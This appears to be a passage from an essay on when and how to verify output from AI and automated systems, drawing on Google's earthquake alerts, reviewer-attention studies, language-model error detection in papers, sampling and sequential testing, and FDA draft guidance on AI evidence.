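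M7 also allows experts to review the predictions if warranted. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* reports that review can bring accuracy close to the reproducibility of the Ames test itself. Review may mainly affect unclear cases. When FDA specialists reviewed predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017, they settled 72% of the inconclusive ones, mostly as negative, but changed only 2.1% of the negative ones to positive. If about 8% of those negatives were mutagenic, as in the companies' data, the reviewers caught at most about a quarter of them. The share may have been lower among the FDA's impurities, but finding out would require laboratory tests on a random sample of the cleared ones.

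## What checking costs, and how much is enough

Laboratory tests on every impurity that two models have cleared would catch most of the mutagenic ones, but they would also use up the time and money that the models save. Other checks involve the same trade. A check is worth making when

chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error in time to change the action × loss avoided > price of the check + cost of delay

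### A rescue team and a ten-year rule

Suppose an image model flags an apartment block as collapsed, and one in five such flags is false. A rescue team that drives to an intact block loses three hours. Scouts could look first, but the team would have to wait an hour for their report, and the scouts would recognise a false flag only 75% of the time. The check would save an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × 3 hours, or 27 minutes, but delay the team by an hour, so the team should leave without waiting for it.

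Now suppose a language model has drafted the evidence for a rule on factory emissions, and its central estimate again has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The error would cost $10 million a year for the ten years the rule is likely to stand. An expert review costs $40,000 and delays the rule by a month, which loses $1 million in benefits.

| | Rescue team | Ten-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is wrong | 20% | 20% |
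| Chance that the check reveals the error in time | 75% | 75% |
| Loss avoided | 3 hours | $100 million |
| Average saving from the check | 0.45 hours | $15 million |
| Price plus delay | 1 hour | $1.04 million |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |
| Error rate at which the check breaks even | 44% | 1.4% |

The last row is useful because agencies rarely know the error rate exactly. The rescue coordinator only has to judge whether more than 44% of flags are false, and the regulator only has to judge whether the chance of an error is above 1.4%.

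This answer applies only to the check in question, and another check on the same claim may still be worthwhile. Someone could phone a shop on the same street while the rescue team loads its truck. Even if the call exposed only one false flag in ten, it would save the team an average of nearly four minutes without delaying anyone. A check has no value if it can't change the action, so the agency may as well save the $40,000 if a minister will issue the rule whatever the reviewers find.

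The formula leaves out the harm done when a check rejects a correct claim. If the scouts mistook one in 20 collapsed buildings for intact ones, people could die under the rubble, and the coordinator would have to add that loss to the right-hand side.

### Earthquake alerts

Some claims stop being useful before anyone can check them. One example is Google's earthquake alerts, which come from an automated prediction system, not a language model. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak waves, followed by slower and more destructive ones. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how stationary phones detect the first waves and report them to a server with a rough location. The server combines the reports to estimate the earthquake's position and magnitude, then sends alerts intended to reach people before the destructive waves arrive. A "Be Aware" alert warns of light shaking,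 while a "Take Action" alert warns of stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm.

Scientists and emergency managers don't have time to approve an earthquake early warning, as Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*. Even the software can't wait long for better data. Google's revised algorithm can estimate a magnitude of 7.4 within 24 seconds of the start of a very large earthquake, according to experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*. Destructive waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they have covered about 85 kilometres by then. Anyone closer than that would feel them before receiving an alert based on that estimate.

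Google's earthquake alert system rarely raises false alarms, but its alerts often arrive after shaking has begun. *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, a *Science* news story reprinted by the Argentine university UNDEF, reports that only three of the 1,279 events that triggered alerts were false, a mistake that thunderstorms can cause. The underlying *Science* paper, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), reports that 85% of people who gave feedback on an alert had felt shaking, but only 36% had received the alert before it began. Another 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards.

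The record of false alarms also leaves out the system's worst failure, which was to underestimate a real earthquake. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 04:17, when most people were asleep. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system put the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step on the scale means about 32 times as much energy, so the estimate implied less than a twenty-thousandth of the real energy. Ten million people were close enough for a Take Action alert, which could have given them up to 35 seconds' warning, but the system sent 469 of them. About half a million people received the quieter alert, which doesn't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

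Large earthquakes are hard for any warning system, but that explains only part of Google's error. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the same earthquake through an algorithm designed for seismometers. The algorithm's magnitude estimate peaked at 6.7, about one unit too low, while Google's was about three units too low. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that a smaller phone network, which relies on volunteers who install an app, provided up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking.

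Google then lengthened the algorithm's initial assessment, excluded phones with too much background noise, and stopped making phones vibrate with each alert, because the vibrations interfered with detecting aftershocks. When the engineers ran the new version on data from the 2023 earthquake, it generated 10 million Take Action alerts. Because they already knew which earthquake it had to catch, this shows that they fixed this failure but doesn't show that the system will do better in the next large earthquake.

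New earthquakes are a fairer test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 99% and a true-positive rate of 90% for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. But that earthquake was far smaller than the one the system had misjudged. In Venezuela in June 2026, the system sent nearly 1.4 million Take Action alerts, according to The Next Web (2026). Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on the system for Google, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that videos showed alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. He counts these videos among the most robust evidence that the system worked. They show that some people got a useful warning, but not how many people got no alert. Google's built-in survey doesn't show this either, because it reaches only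 people who received one. A survey of randomly chosen phone owners in the affected area would.

When nobody can check a claim in time, the checking must happen before and after the event. In February 2025, Google's alert system warned phone users in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that Brazil's seismometers, which can register tremors below magnitude 2, had recorded nothing. The coordinator of the seismometer network suspected that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. Local calibration matters more now that Google has expanded the alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*. Good results in the first 98 may not carry over to places with different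 earthquakes and fewer phones.

### Rare failures

The rule of three gives the number of checks needed when none of them finds an error, and each error found along the way raises that number. These are the checks needed for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below a given limit:

| Limit | No errors found | One error found | Three errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |

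Three false alerts in 1,279 events therefore put the true false-alert rate below about 0.6%, if the events are independent and future ones are similar. That is a strong result, but mostly for moderate earthquakes. The experts at Science Media Centre Spain say the main weakness of warning systems is earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above. Only a few that large happen each year, and many start under the ocean, far from any phone. Showing that the system fails in fewer than 10% of these earthquakes would require about 30 successes in a row, which would take many years to collect.

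### Money and access

A quick inspection of a building's exterior takes roughly 10 to 30 minutes under ATC-20, a procedure that US inspectors use after earthquakes, and a detailed inspection takes one to four hours. Detailed inspections of every building that the Microsoft lab's map flagged in Venezuela would take 8,400 to 33,600 hours. Detailed inspections of a random sample of 400 buildings would take 400 to 1,600 hours. At $50 an hour, the sample would cost $20,000 to $80,000, at least a thousand times what the World Food Programme spent on its AI analysis of 2.1 million buildings in Colombia.

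Expert reviewers are also scarce. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a careful line-by-line check of a mathematical paper can take days. It estimates that three leading AI conferences will receive about 74,000 submissions in 2026, up from 17,000 in 2020. If three reviewers spent five hours each on every paper, the reviews would take 1.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 550 people.

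Spending more on checking doesn't help if someone else holds the data. After the 2023 earthquakes, Google told the BBC that its alerts had "performed well". Reporters spent months asking people across the affected area and found no one who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake struck. The reason became clear only when Google's researchers published their analysis more than two years after the disaster. Gavin Hayes of the US Geological Survey described their paper as the system's first attempt to provide public information, and hoped that a public archive would follow.

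Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worries that some governments may not build their own warning systems because Google already provides one. That would also make Google's alerts harder to check, since Brazil could refute the false ones only because it had its own seismometers.

### How well people catch rare errors

People who review output that is nearly always right tend to miss the errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a reviewer looking for a few invented citations among thousands of real ones faces a similar task. If 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, a 30% miss rate lets 30 errors through. An agency that had tested its reviewers on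 equal numbers of right and wrong claims might have expected only seven.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts too, though less often. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

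Better AI can make reviewers less accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI.

An agency can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting errors. Suppose it hides 50 false claims in a large batch and the reviewers find 35, or 70%. If they also find 21 real errors, the batch probably contained about 30 real errors, so about nine remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. It also helps if reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, though this takes longer.

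### How well language models catch errors

A widely repeated figure suggests that AI is a poor reviewer. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that current AI catches 21% of errors in scientific manuscripts. The figure matches the best result in Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which tested ten models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best performer, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

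That figure is out of date. In June 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on 29 of the errors. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%).

Better models explain only part of the gain. The 29 errors were all in equations or proofs. Given four attempts, o3 had also done better on such errors, catching 63% of them compared with 38% of errors of all kinds. Jayaram and colleagues used a more flexible grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The retraction notices might have been in the newer models' training data. Still, the models of early 2025 could not have come close to 90% recall on mathematical errors.

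False flags use up the time that an automated reviewer saves. At o3's precision, a person would have to examine about 16 flags to find one acknowledged error, which would take four hours at 15 minutes per flag. Jayaram and colleagues do not give the new tool's precision on the 29 errors. When they offered the tool to researchers before two conferences, 56% of survey respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Many others therefore had to spend time sorting sound criticism from unsound. At the second conference, 35% said it had found a significant theoretical problem, and for them the checking may well have been worthwhile. But fewer than one in five of the more than 4,700 reviewed submissions produced a survey response, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

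### Spending a limited budget

Suppose a language model has drafted 1,000 claims for an agency, 50 of them are wrong, and staff have time to check 100. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors. If staff can pick out the riskiest 100, they might find 30. That corrects more errors, but anyone who applied the 30% error rate to all 1,000 claims would expect 300 errors instead of 50.

Splitting the budget gives some of both benefits. Staff could check a random 60 of the riskiest 100 claims and a random 40 of the other 900. They would find about 18 errors in the first group and one in the second. Scaling up these results gives estimates of 30 errors among the risky claims and 22 or 23 among the rest, close to the true total of 50. The second estimate is very uncertain, though, because finding one error in 40 checks is compatible with anything from one error to nearly 120 among the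 900.

"Riskiest" should mean the highest expected loss, not just the highest chance of error. A claim that is 30% likely to be wrong, and would cost $10,000 if it were, has an expected loss of $3,000. One that is 2% likely to be wrong, and would cost $5 million, has an expected loss of $100,000, so staff should check it first if the two checks take about the same effort. Ranking claims by a language model's own confidence would put these two in the opposite order and push the model's most confident mistakes to the bottom of the list. A few random checks guard against both problems. They also give drafters a reason to be careful with claims they would otherwise expect no one to check.

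*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes choosing what to check with a mixture of prediction markets, statistical thresholds and software that looks for anomalies. The software might miss an invented citation with a realistic title and journal. The proposal to give each claim a status based on how deeply someone has verified it seems easier to put into practice. For example, a damage map could show which buildings an inspector has visited.

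Staff also need to decide in advance when to stop checking. An official who keeps checking until 20 claims in a row are correct will eventually get such a run from almost any system. If 5% of claims are wrong, it takes 36 checks on average.

Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this trap. Suppose an agency would accept an error rate of 1% but not 5%, and wants at most about a 5% risk of deciding wrongly in either case. After each check, staff calculate how much more likely the results so far would be at a 5% error rate than at 1%. A correct claim multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.99, and an error multiplies it by 5. They accept the batch when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19. In practice:

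- If they find no errors, they accept after 72 checks.
- If they find one error along the way, they need 112.
- They reject the batch if they find two errors in the first eight checks or three in the first 48.

A very bad batch therefore uses little of the budget. The method tests the whole batch's error rate, so staff must draw the claims at random.

### FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to match the amount of checking to the stakes when drug companies use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the "model risk", plans and runs tests in proportion to that risk, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that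 role.

Model risk depends on the model's influence, meaning how much the decision relies on its output compared with other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of FDA's examples, a model picks out trial participants who are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction and so don't need close monitoring. If nothing else informs that choice, both influence and consequence are high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently. A wrong dose could still be serious, but the second measurement reduces the model's influence, so the company needs less evidence.

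Influence and consequence cover much of the decision rule. Influence affects how likely an error is to change the decision, and consequence is the resulting loss. Model risk leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which makes sense because the tests are meant to estimate that chance. A company therefore can't avoid thorough testing of a high-stakes model just by asserting that the model is accurate.

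The guidance has a gap in its coverage of written evidence. It excludes AI that companies use for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A company might assume that this exclusion covers a language model summarising the literature, although an invented study in the summary could mislead a reviewer. The guidance also sets no standard for FDA's own use of Elsa.

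FDA issued the guidance as a draft in January 2025, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026. Even a final version wouldn't create legal duties, because FDA guidance contains only recommendations.

### Acting on unverified output

Seismologists have made a careful case for acting on warnings that will usually turn out to be false. In the analysis by Minson and colleagues, what matters is how the cost of acting compares with the damage it prevents. Acting pays when

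probability of damage > cost of acting / damage prevented

They give the example of a printer whose presses would jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Stopping the presses in time costs $200. By this rule, the printer should stop them whenever the chance of a jam is above 20%, even if most of the stops prove unnecessary.

Minson and colleagues simulated millions of earthquakes to compare probability cut-offs for taking protective action, assuming that the possible damage was 100 times the cost of acting. Acting only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely reduced total losses by only 28%, because it missed most of the damaging earthquakes. Acting at 5% reduced them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false. Ducking under a table takes a few seconds, so most people should accept many false alerts. Nuclear plant operators can tolerate fewer, because an emergency shutdown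 can cost more than $250 million.

The same reasoning supports using an unchecked damage map to send rescue teams to buildings. But it requires a roughly correct probability, and the simulated system was given every earthquake's exact magnitude. In Türkiye, the magnitude estimate was so wrong that a more cautious cut-off would have helped little. If Google had sent the loud alarm to everyone who received the quieter one, it would have reached about half a million people instead of 10 million. An agency can act on a claim without checking it only if someone has checked enough earlier claims to know how far to trust the system.

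People may also stop responding if most warnings are false. In Google's survey, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still called it very helpful, which is somewhat reassuring. But these people chose to answer, and the system's alerts usually came with shaking, so their answers don't show how they would feel if four alerts in five were false.

An agency also has to consider how acting on a claim would affect other people. If an image model wrongly flags a house, sending an inspector wastes an hour of the agency's time. Demolishing the house because of the same flag might take little more of the agency's time and money, but the owner would lose a home that no later check could restore.
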